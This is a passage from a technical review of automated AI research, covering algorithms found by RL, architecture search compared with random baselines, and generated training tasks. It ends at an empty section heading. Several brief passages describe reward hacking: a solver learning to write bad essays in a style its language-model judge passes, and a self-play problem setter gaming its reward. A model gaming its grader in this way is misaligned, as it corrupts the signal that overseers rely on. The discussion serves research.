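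The collection contains about 99 billion problems, but they are less varied than that total suggests. Multi-agent RL accounts for 98% of them, and many problems differ only in which datasets they use. The 14 areas are a better guide to how much the collection covers.

In the first results, from Goldie and colleagues, standard human algorithms outranked agents built on three open models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a fixed selection of problems. The agents ranked lower even though they could have passed by writing out those algorithms from memory. The best agent, built on DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in 66% of attempts, but in only 41% when it had to write every part of the algorithm. These models were weaker than the best available by late 2026, so the results are an early baseline and don't show the limit of what machines can do.

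DiscoGen can also train the agents that search for algorithms. Goldie and colleagues had another model rewrite the DeepSeek agent's instructions 30 times, each time after seeing how the agent had performed. The agent's rating on hidden tests was 1,067 when it practised on a different problem each time, against 965 when it practised on the same problem throughout. In areas it had never practised, the ratings were 1,024 and 983, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

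### What people still build

Each of these searches covers only part of a learning algorithm. The designers always chose the training tasks and the score to maximise, and the table shows what else they decided in each case.

| Method | What the search found | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| LPG and GROOVE | Targets for the policy and predictions | The form of the update, the inputs to the rule, and A2C as GROOVE's yardstick |
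| DiscoRL | Targets for the policy and predictions | The value estimate and its loss, the optimiser, the store of experience |
| DQNReg | One extra term in DQN's loss | The rest of DQN, and the list of allowed operations |
| Discovered Policy Optimisation | The drift penalty | The Mirror Learning framework, and the final formula |
| DiscoPOP | Code for one component | The algorithm it starts from and the surrounding program |
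| AlphaEvolve's game algorithms | How regrets build up and become a strategy | The general method of minimising regret |

Searches that leave more of the algorithm open need more compute and work less reliably. LPG replaced nearly the whole update rule and trailed A2C on Atari, whereas DQNReg added one term and beat DQN. DiscoRL is the main exception, though it needed a very large amount of compute. These results support Clune's claim that algorithms can take over parts of the design, but most successes so far build on human-designed algorithms rather than replace them.

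### A fair test at equal compute

A discovered rule should save at least as much experience as the search for it used. Suppose the search takes $D$ steps, and the rule then trains each agent to the same standard as the best human-designed algorithm in $c$ fewer steps. The savings match the search after $D/c$ agents. For the early DiscoRL rule, $D$ was about 34.2 billion. If the rule saved half of a 200-million-step training run, it would make up for the search after about 342 agents. That is a small number for an algorithm in general use, so a long search can be worthwhile if the savings are real and carry over to new problems.

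A result from supervised learning gives reason for caution about the second condition. In 2022 Luke Metz and colleagues at Google introduced VeLO, a neural network that replaces an optimiser such as Adam and needs no tuning of the learning rate. They trained it on a huge variety of small problems. Goldie and colleagues say that meta-learning on this scale takes thousands of TPU-months, whereas Disco103's search took about 170 TPU core-months. VeLO did very well on problems like those it had trained on, but less well on much larger models and much longer runs, where a better optimiser would save the most money.

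No study has yet given people and machines the same budget. *GREMLIN* calls for discovery runs with equal compute on different kinds of generated game, which would show what kinds lead to the best algorithms. A broader comparison is needed to settle whether machines write better algorithms than people. One group would use a fixed budget to learn a neural rule, and another would use it to have a current language model write code. Others would use it to tune and combine the best human algorithms. All the resulting algorithms would train the same networks for the same number of steps, with equal stores of experience and equal tuning on the test tasks. Each group would repeat its search several times, since the result of a single run may be due to luck.

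The test tasks should be new and include the conditions that have caused trouble so far: small networks, short runs, unusually large or small rewards, rules that change partway through and partners that also learn. If a learned rule performed best under those conditions, that would strongly support Clune's second pillar. If it performed best only on tasks like those used to find it, it would still be useful as a specialised tool. If the language model's code performed best, algorithms would still be designing algorithms, but they would be building on human knowledge, as at Recursive and Sakana AI.

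## Does architecture search beat human designers and random choice?

Architecture is another of the pillars that Clune wants algorithms to build, and researchers have automated its design on a large scale since 2016. Early searches found networks that set records in image recognition, but networks picked at random from the same search spaces did nearly as well. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the people who designed the search spaces and training procedures. In language models, search has mainly made networks more efficient to train or run.

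### An RL controller that writes networks

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) treats a network's design as a sequence of choices. A small recurrent network, called the controller, makes the choices one at a time. For each layer, it picks the number of filters, their height and width, and which earlier layers to take input from. A program then builds the network, trains it on CIFAR-10 images and measures its accuracy on 5,000 images held out from training.

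The reward $R$ is that accuracy cubed, which widens the gaps between good networks. If a design consists of choices $a_1$ to $a_T$, the controller's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})\,(R_k - b)$$

where $m$ is the number of networks in the batch and $b$ is a moving average of earlier rewards. Suppose $b$ is 0.73. A network with 93% accuracy earns 0.80, so the controller becomes more likely to repeat all of its choices. A network with 85% accuracy earns 0.61, and its choices become less likely. The formula can't tell which choice in a design deserved the credit, so the controller needs thousands of networks to find out.

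The search tried 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. The best network had 39 layers and an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which reduced the error to 3.65%. A comparable hand-designed network, DenseNet, had an error of 3.74%, and a more refined DenseNet had 3.46%. With Zoph and Le's manual change, the search roughly matched the best human designers.

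### Evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched for two small cells and stacked copies of them in a fixed pattern. One cell keeps the image the same size and the other shrinks it. Each cell has five steps, and each step applies an operation to each of two earlier results and adds the outputs.

The search starts with 100 random designs, then repeatedly copies and mutates the best of a sample of 25 and discards the oldest in the population. Co-Reyes and colleagues later used the same loop to find DQNReg. Because the search discards the oldest network instead of the worst, a network that scored well by chance soon disappears, and its design survives only if its descendants also train well.

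Real and colleagues' evolutionary search trained 20,000 small networks in about a week on 450 GPUs. They enlarged the best design, AmoebaNet-A, and retrained it on ImageNet, where it scored 82.8% accuracy. The best hand-designed network in their comparison was of similar size and scored 81.5%. NASNet-A, which an RL controller had found in the same search space, scored 82.7%. A much larger AmoebaNet-A set a record of 83.9%. In five runs of each method, evolution and RL both beat random search.

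This beat the human designs of the time. But the list of operations contained only convolutions, pooling (which summarises small patches) and a do-nothing option, so no search in that space could have found attention. Attention is the central operation in the transformer, which people later used to build very strong image classifiers.

### Gradient descent with shared weights

Almost all of the computation in these searches went into training thousands of separate networks. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) instead trains one large network that contains all the candidates. Each connection computes a mixture of the possible operations, weighted by the numbers $\alpha$, as in the gradient-based searches described earlier.

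The search alternates between adjusting the network's weights $w$ to reduce the error on training images and adjusting $\alpha$ to reduce the error on held-out images. Ideally, each change to $\alpha$ would take into account how the weights would end up after full training. DARTS looks only one training step of size $\xi$ ahead and follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\alpha \mathcal{L}_{val}\big(w - \xi \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{train}(w, \alpha),\; \alpha\big)$$

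DARTS uses the same kind of meta-gradient as MAML, but to optimize the architecture instead of the starting weights. After the search, it discards the trained weights and trains the chosen network from scratch.

Fitting $\alpha$ to held-out images is essential. When Liu and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $w$ to the same data, the error rose from 2.76% to at least 3.56%, which was worse than their random baseline.

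| Network | How it was designed | Cutout in training | CIFAR-10 error | Parameters | Search cost, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC | By people | No | 3.46% | 25.6 million | None |
| Zoph and Le's best | RL controller | No | 3.65% | 37.4 million | About 11,200 |
| NASNet-A | RL controller, cells only | No | 3.41% | 3.3 million | 2,000 |
| NASNet-A | RL controller, cells only | Yes | 2.65% | 3.3 million | 2,000 |
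| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | Yes | 2.55% | 2.8 million | 3,150 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | Yes | 2.76% | 3.3 million | 4 |
| Random baseline | Best of 24 random designs | Yes | 3.29% | 3.2 million | 4 |

The figure of 11,200 is based on the two weeks that *Neural Architecture Search* reports for the first search. Elsken and colleagues' longer estimate would raise it. DARTS reduced the computation by a factor of several hundred or more with little loss of accuracy.

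Cutout, a training trick that blanks out a random square of each image, seems to account for most of the drop in NASNet-A's error from 3.41% to 2.65%, or 0.76 percentage points. DARTS beat random choice by only 0.53 points, so the human-designed trick seems to have been worth at least as much as the search.

### How shared weights can misrank networks

When candidate architectures share weights, the search scores each one with weights that must also suit the others. Suppose three architectures each have a single weight $w$, and the table shows their errors.

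| Architecture | Error as a function of $w$ | Lowest error when trained alone | Error with the shared weight, $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(w-5)^2 + 1$ | 1 | 10 |
| B | $w^2 + 2$ | 2 | 6 |
| C | $(w-1)^2 + 3$ | 3 | 4 |

Training one shared weight on all three architectures, each equally often, leads to $w=2$, which minimises their average error. This weight reverses the true ranking. A is the best architecture but comes last, because it needs a very different weight from the one that suits B and C.

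Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, checked whether this happens in practice. They trained every network in a space of just 32 recurrent networks for predicting text separately ten times to get its true rank, then ranked the networks using shared weights. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no correlation. Tau averaged −0.004 over ten runs. In a typical run, the shared weights put the sixth-best network first.

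For image networks, the agreement was better but still weak. In a space of 423,624 networks, tau was 0.195, so the shared weights put only about 60% of pairs in the right order. When Yu and colleagues gave two existing search methods the true accuracies instead, the chance of beating a randomly picked network rose from 7% to 90% for ENAS and from 62% to 92% for NAO. The inaccurate scores, rather than the search strategies, had limited both methods.

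*NATS-Bench* (2020) also found that shared weights usually fail to distinguish between candidates as the search space grows, which is when a quick score would be most useful. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) reports one case in which a search guided by shared weights had a 61% chance of beating a random search that took the same time, where 50% would mean no advantage.

### What random choice achieves

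The first architecture searches were compared with weak random baselines. The ENAS experiments used one random network, and the DARTS experiments used the best of 8 or 24. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computation as DARTS used. Their program trained many random networks briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times longer, and repeated the process. It could try over 300 networks for predicting text and over 700 for classifying images. They also tested random search with shared weights.

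The table shows the results on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Method | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| LSTM with a richer output layer, designed by people | 54.4 |
| Random search with shared weights, two runs | 55.5 and 56.5 |
| DARTS, published result and repeat | 55.7 and 55.9 |
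| Standard LSTM with well-tuned training settings | 56.3 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| ENAS, retrained with the DARTS code | 58.6 |

The LSTM, a recurrent network that people designed in the 1990s, did almost as well as the best networks found by search when it was trained with good settings. With a better output layer, it beat them all. On CIFAR-10, DARTS did slightly better than random search with shared weights. Li and Talwalkar measured an error of 2.78% when they repeated DARTS and 2.85% for their first random search. Five more random searches brought the average error for random search to 2.92%.

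They also looked at 12 papers from major conferences that introduced new search methods. None included everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Most reported only the best network, apparently from a single search, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

Yu and colleagues ran each search method ten times and compared the architectures it chose with single architectures picked at random. In the DARTS search space for images, the random architectures averaged 96.48% accuracy, while the averages for four search methods ranged from 95.99% to 96.86%. On text, the random architectures did better than those chosen by DARTS and NAO and about as well as those chosen by ENAS.

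One explanation is that people had already removed most of the bad networks from the search space. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested this by fully training 214 random networks from the DARTS space. The worst was 96.18% accurate and the best 97.56%. Replacing the usual operations with a deliberately poor set lowered accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. The hand-designed way of stacking and connecting the cells mattered more than the operations the search was choosing.

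Yang and colleagues also compared eight search methods with random picks on five image datasets, using each method's own search space and training procedure. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than the random average. The largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points, whereas switching from the simplest training procedure to the most elaborate added more than 3. Retraining the same networks with a different random seed changed their ranking (tau of 0.48), so when differences are this small, a search is partly selecting networks that got lucky in training.

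These experiments mostly used small datasets and narrow spaces, so there was little for a search to find. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), Bender, Liu and colleagues used ImageNet and much larger spaces, and required every network to run within a fixed time on a phone. Their method, TuNAS, combines an RL controller with shared weights and trains those weights more carefully than earlier methods did. Picking the best of 20 random networks takes about as much computation as one TuNAS search.

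| Possible networks | Best of 20 random | TuNAS | Best known design |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 75.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| $10^{28}$ | 74.4% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| $10^{43}$ | 74.1% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

Here search clearly beats random choice, and its advantage grows with the size of the search space. Even trying 250 random networks didn't close the gap. But TuNAS only matched researchers' existing designs, which had come partly from earlier searches. This suggests that a well-built search can replace a lot of skilled tuning within a family of networks that people already understand, but an AI-GA would have to find new families.

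### What search gave language models

Two Google projects applied evolutionary search to the transformer. The Evolved Transformer (2019) started from the human design and searched for variants that translated English into German better. The resulting model matched the quality of a large standard transformer while using 37.6% fewer parameters. Primer (2021) searched at a lower level, over the basic operations in the program that defines the model. Most of its gain came from squaring the output of one common operation and adding a small convolution to the attention layers. At 500 million parameters, Primer reached the same quality as a standard transformer with about a quarter of the training compute.

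A fourfold saving is large, and Nvidia later used the squaring trick in its Nemotron-4 models. But many proposed changes to the transformer look good in one laboratory and not in others. When another Google team compared dozens of them in the same set-up in 2021, most made no meaningful difference. Both projects started from the transformer and did not replace it.

More recent searches start with a language model that someone has already trained. Nvidia's Puzzle (2024) builds cheaper alternatives to each layer and trains each alternative to imitate the original layer's output. Then it solves an optimisation problem. If alternative $j_l$ for layer $l$ has quality $q_l(j_l)$ and running cost $c_l(j_l)$, the task is to

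$$\text{maximise } \sum_l q_l(j_l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_l c_l(j_l) \le C$$

where $C$ is the hardware budget. With 80 layers and 50 alternatives for each, there are about $10^{136}$ possible models, but Puzzle would have to train and score only 4,000 layers. It turned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into one of 51 billion that ran 2.17 times as fast and kept 98.4% of the original's accuracy on benchmarks.

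Like sharing weights, scoring parts separately is risky because a part may work well only with certain others. The risk is smaller here because every alternative imitates the same layer. In the example of the three architectures, it would be as if A, B and C all needed nearly the same weight.

Jet-Nemotron, also from Nvidia (2025), concentrates on attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, which becomes slow for long texts. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, which is faster but loses detail. The Jet-Nemotron search found which layers of a trained model needed ordinary attention, and the team replaced it in the rest. Its 2-billion-parameter model matched or beat similar open models in accuracy and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast. That could make a great difference to what people can afford to run, although it is still a faster way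 of doing what existing models already did.

### Language models as designers

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, had language models do the designing. Their system, ASI-Arch, proposes a new form of linear attention, runs the experiment, analyses the result and uses the analysis in its next proposal. The starting point was DeltaNet, a human design that stores its summary in a matrix $S$. For each token, the network computes a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a step size $\beta_t$, then updates

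$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The bracket is the difference between the value to be stored and the value the matrix currently returns for that key. The update is one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$. DeltaNet's architecture therefore contains a small learning algorithm, and searching for better linear attention also means searching for a better inner loop. This makes Clune's first two pillars, meta-learning architectures and meta-learning the learning algorithms, hard to separate here.

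ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 designs that Xu and colleagues call state of the art. The best improved on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2, a well-known human design, does. That gain could still be small, because the ratio doesn't show how much Mamba2 improved on DeltaNet. The paper first appeared as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", the title under which *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it. The comparison to AlphaGo was too generous, because AlphaGo beat one of the best players in the world at the full game, while ASI-Arch searched with models of about 20 million parameters and tested its finds at about 340 million. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the larger test models.

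A search this long can also produce a winner by luck. If all 1,773 designs were exactly as good as DeltaNet, and random variation in training moved each benchmark score by a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the top-scoring design would still appear about one point better than DeltaNet. Retraining and retesting it would expose the error, so the results of the later, larger tests matter much more than the scores during the search.

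*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it almost certainly describes the same experiments, not a replication. A design counted if it beat DeltaNet in a verification phase, which was a modest standard because people had already published improvements on DeltaNet. The system also began with about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers, so it was extending human work. A program checked that no design could look at future tokens, which would have let it read the next word instead of predicting it. Five designs went on to larger tests.

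A stricter successor experiment, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026), used 16 AI researchers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for 80 rounds of research. Once each researcher had taken a turn, the bandit algorithm UCB chose who would work next, treating each researcher as an arm. The human design to beat was GDN2, a 2026 descendant of DeltaNet. Designs that needed more computation got fewer training tokens, so a design couldn't win just by using more computation. The search used models of about 150 million parameters, and the best design was then tested at 1.3 billion. That is nearly four times the size of ASI-Arch's test models, but still far smaller than leading models.

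Needing 80 rounds instead of 1,773 suggests that stronger language models get more out of each experiment. Language models can now also write the search space, which is the other critical choice. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a model divides a network into 10 to 20 slots and suggests four to eight alternatives for each. An evolutionary search then explores the resulting space of about a million to $10^{18}$ networks, using at most 160 evaluations. The paper includes a control that starts from purely random designs, which early papers often lacked. Yang and colleagues had asked whether a method with a better hand-tuned search space was really better at automation, but when a machine writes the space, the quality of that space is part of what the automated method achieved.

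### Why agents are harder

The results above all concern images or text. Searching for the architecture of an RL agent is harder because the scores are much noisier. Refaei Afshar and colleagues list variation between random seeds and the computation needed for repeated full training among the practical obstacles, and argue that methods for automating ordinary machine learning can't be applied directly to RL.

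Suppose one architecture averages 105 points on a game and another 100, and each varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 20. If both get $n$ runs, the better one has the higher average with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{20}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one run each, this is 57%. Reaching 95% takes 87 runs each, or 87,000 for a search over 1,000 architectures. A search can drop the obviously bad ones early, but it still needs many runs to separate the best. If it simply took the highest of 1,000 single scores, and all the architectures were equally good, the winner would look about 65 points better than average.

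The architecture also affects what data an agent collects, because different networks explore differently. During a search with shared weights, the agent learns from experience gathered by a mixture of all the candidates, which might differ from what the final architecture would have gathered on its own.

The published results are modest. The 2021 gradient-based search for game-playing agents, described earlier, roughly matched a human-designed network on its maze game. In 2019, Adam Gaier and David Ha searched for networks that could do a task when every connection had the same weight, testing each network with several values of that weight. They found small networks that could balance a pole, walk and drive a simulated car without any weight training, which shows that an architecture can encode useful behaviour by itself. But each network was built for a single task, and general intelligence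 needs an architecture that helps an agent learn many tasks.

### Cheaper networks or more capable ones?

If a searched architecture reaches every level of quality with a quarter of the computation, the standard one can match it with four times as much. Primer's gain is of this kind, so it doesn't give an agent any ability that more computation wouldn't. It would still help an AI-GA, because saving computation in the innermost training loop allows more runs of the outer ones.

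Architecture can affect what a network is able to do, as well as how much compute it needs. One example is the task of tracking the positions of five cups as someone keeps swapping them. A recurrent network can follow any number of swaps because it needs to remember only the current order. Theorists have shown that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer of fixed depth can't do this in a single pass for every number of swaps. It can if it writes down the order as it goes, which is one reason why letting language models reason at length helps so much. The transformer did better in a practical case, the Adaptive Agent, where it learned to adapt in XLand and a plain recurrent network couldn't. In both cases, the better architecture was designed by people rather than found by a search.

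To show that search can find an architecture with a new capability, researchers could pick tasks on which transformers barely improve as training computation grows tenfold and then a hundredfold. One such task might be learning an unfamiliar game over thousands of attempts with fixed weights. The search should build architectures from basic mathematical operations, without using the final tasks. The resulting architecture would have a new capability if it kept improving where the transformer had stalled, and did so again when another team trained it at several sizes with new random seeds. Random search and a team of human designers should get the same budget. If they found something equally good, the result would be evidence for looking beyond the transformer, but not for any particular way of searching.

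## Where would enough training tasks come from?

Every search for an architecture or a learning rule scores its candidates on tasks, and so far people have supplied either the tasks or the program that generates them. Critics therefore object that meta-learning only moves the work from designing algorithms to designing tasks, and that a system built this way can be no more general than its tasks. The Adaptive Agent improved when trained on more tasks but still lacked a skill that its generated tasks rarely required.

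The proposed answer is to automate the creation of tasks as well. By late 2026, programs could produce coding problems, simulated offices and 3D worlds in almost any quantity. It is harder to make sure a generated task is solvable and worth learning.

### Breeding obstacle courses

POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, a simulated two-legged robot with a small neural network as its controller. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had the program repeat three steps:

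1. It makes altered copies of courses whose walkers score at least 200, which usually means reaching the end. A copy may have wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground. POET keeps copies on which the walker scores between 50 and 300, favours the most novel, and drops the oldest courses once it has more than 20.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

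A walker solved a course if it reached the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had invented and solved, and used the same optimiser to train new walkers directly on each course, five times per course. On three of these courses, the best scores were 17.9 (wide gaps), 39.6 (rough ground) and 13.6 (high stumps). Because a fall costs 100 points, these walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle.

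In a tougher comparison, new walkers got as much training as POET had used, on a series of steadily harder courses leading to the target. They often solved targets in the easiest of three grades of difficulty but fell short in the other two. Without moving walkers between courses, POET solved no course in the hardest grade.

In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to move on its knees. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where it had to stand to get over them, and later moved the standing version back to the flat course. With further training there, it scored 349, while the kneeling walker reached 309 in the same time.

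The comparison favours POET because it uses only courses that POET had managed to solve. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target set in advance. Each walker is also a specialist, and every course has the same goal. The researchers argue that a system with a fixed task will never produce an AI that writes poetry or invents mathematics, and that the reward must eventually change too.

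### Why regret rules out impossible tasks

People chose POET's limits of 50 and 300 for one kind of walker. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method intended to let the right difficulty emerge from training. One network designs a maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls. Two agents then attempt it: the protagonist, which the researchers want to train, and an antagonist on the designer's side. The designer and the antagonist both earn the regret, which here is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. GROOVE later adapted this measure. The protagonist learns to reduce the regret.

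Suppose an agent receives a reward of $1 - 0.01n$ for reaching the goal in $n$ steps and 0 for failing. The antagonist solves every solvable maze.

| Maze | Protagonist's average | Antagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, 10 steps | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| One wall, 20 steps | 0.20 (succeeds one time in four) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Long maze, 60 steps | 0.04 (succeeds one time in ten) | 0.40 | 0.36 |
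| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer rewarded for making the protagonist fail would surround the goal with walls, but a designer rewarded for regret gets nothing for that maze because both agents fail. The single wall gives the designer the most reward until the protagonist masters it, and then the long maze does.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had drawn. PAIRED's agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained on mazes designed only to make them fail solved the labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved the harder maze. Agents trained on randomly generated mazes solved neither.

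But regret doesn't distinguish a hard maze that neither agent has solved yet from an impossible one, since both score zero. Luck can also raise regret, because PAIRED compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average one. For example, in a game where the goal moves at random between two doors and each attempt allows one guess, an antagonist with four attempts has a best score of 1 about 94% of the time, while the protagonist averages 0.5. The designer would keep receiving a reward of about 0.44 even though the game has nothing to learn.

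### The argument that open-endedness is essential

PAIRED finds the right difficulty within a set of mazes that people defined. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, ask what it would take for a system to go on producing worthwhile things without limit. Their definition involves an observer who sees a sequence of artifacts, such as obstacle courses or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if, however far ahead one looks, something less predictable is still to come:

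$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always helps:

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system keeps producing output that an observer finds both novel and learnable. Television static isn't open-ended, because nothing new remains to learn once the observer knows its statistics. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise isn't open-ended either, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

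By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended for human players, but only within Go. They learned from its strategies and still lost to new ones. The Adaptive Agent was open-ended for about a month of training before its novelty began to level off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limits of its task space and network. POET will run out of novelty once its walkers can cross every terrain that its settings allow.

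They argue that a superhuman AI must make discoveries that are new to people and that people can learn from. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't do this forever, because an observer who had learned the dataset would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. They accept that a sufficient dataset might exist in principle, but think nobody could efficiently collect it in advance, because records of how people make discoveries are patchy. The system would have to form hypotheses and test them, as scientists do.

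The first step is close to true by definition. The practical claim is a forecast that larger models trained on passive data would soon stop improving enough. AI companies never tested this cleanly because they added large amounts of RL.

The definition also leaves out what makes something interesting. Hughes and colleagues say that this depends on the observer's choice of $\ell$, meaning which features are worth predicting, so somebody or something still has to choose. Otherwise, a generator could produce any number of learnable tasks that all involve kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different places.

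### A language model as the judge

People find it hard to say what makes a task interesting, but they have written a lot about what interests them. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using a language model trained on that writing to judge which tasks are interesting. Tasks picked this way worked better for training than random tasks or tasks chosen only because the agent was making progress on them.

OMNI could choose only among tasks in a narrow, predefined space. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a project that Clune co-led, had the language model write new tasks as code. The program keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed. It gives the model a few related tasks and prompts it for another that is new, interesting and learnable. The model describes the task, then writes Python code for the scene, the reward and the end of the episode. The program then prompts a model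 to compare the new task with similar ones in the archive and reject it if it is dull. An RL agent trains on each accepted task, usually starting from a policy that solved a related one, and additional code checks whether the agent succeeded.

In one short run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed to learn six. When an agent couldn't get through a cluttered terrain, the model generated a course with fewer obstacles. The generated tasks were significantly less diverse when either the archive or the instruction to make tasks interesting was removed.

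The evidence for progress is partly circular, because one of the two measures counts only tasks that a language model finds interesting. The other measures how widely the task descriptions spread out, which avoids this problem. The success check is a more practical weakness, since it agreed with human judges only 72.7% of the time. New tasks build on those the archive lists as learned, so a task wrongly marked as learned can mislead later steps. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task and offer no evidence that skills generalise. Their tasks also had to run in one physics simulator, although Python could in principle express any environment a computer can run.

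### Models that set their own problems

Code can check some answers exactly. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both sets problems and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of these from the others. It might predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

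As the solver, the model earns reward for correct answers. As the setter, it earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. With eight attempts, a problem it solves twice earns 0.75, one it solves seven times earns 0.125, and one it always or never solves earns nothing. Like regret, this excludes impossible and mastered problems, but it needs no second agent.

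All the problems concerned code, but the gains transferred to mathematics. Two 7-billion-parameter models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points on average on mathematics tests, while specialist coding models gained only 0.65 points from ordinary RL. However, "zero data" describes only this stage of training. Earlier training had included a great deal of human mathematics, and, as with other RL on reasoning, the practice may mostly have brought out what the models had already learned.

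The same loop can deteriorate without an interpreter to check the answers. R-Zero, another 2025 system, treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 of its questions from each of five rounds and used GPT-5.6 Sol to check them. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over those rounds. To select questions of middling difficulty, R-Zero kept those on which 30% to 80% of the answers agreed, but only 27.64% of the questions that passed this filter in the last round were valid. This is probably because questions with no right answer also produce scattered answers, so the filter keeps them as if they were moderately difficult.

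The problem seems to affect more than one system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a study which found that self-play collapses by default if either the filter on training data fails or the reward loses its link to reality. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites another study, which attributes the plateau in long runs to a problem setter that games its reward. Questions can also become repetitive. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which the same question reappears in new wording.

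Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis from experiments with coding tasks in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. The loop makes more data, but the model can learn less and less from it. One of their remedies is to bring in outside material, which partly concedes Sutton's objection to synthetic data, since the new information has to come from somewhere other than the model. SPICE, a system described in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse*, brings in such material by basing its questions on passages from a collection of documents.

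### When no program can check the answer

Most human work can't be graded the way a sorting algorithm can, by running it and checking the output. There is no such test for whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is sensible. The usual substitute is to have a language model grade the work, but then the reward is only as good as the model's judgment.

Training makes the judge's errors matter more. Suppose a judge rejects every bad essay except those in one confident style, which at first make up 2% of the bad essays, so it seems 98% reliable. RL reinforces whatever passes, so the solver may come to write all its bad essays in that style, and the judge will then pass them all. DeepSeek used preference rewards only briefly when training R1 because of this kind of exploitation.

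*J-Zero* (2026) argues that a fixed judge may also limit how far the solver can improve, so it trains the judge alongside the setter and the solver. Its setter is trained to produce tasks on which the solver scores poorly. Without some restraint, that incentive leads to walled-in goals, so the judge has to recognise bad questions as well as bad answers. If scores rise while the judge is changing, an outside test is needed to determine whether the solver has improved or the judge has become more lenient.

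*G-Zero* (2026) reviews other methods that need no judge and derive the reward from the model's internal signals, for instance the probability it assigns to a reference answer. This can reward an essay for leading to the expected conclusion, but not for reaching a better one that the reference lacks. Silver and Sutton propose using real consequences instead. These are more trustworthy, but for a business plan they can take months to appear.

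### Simulated offices and simulated worlds

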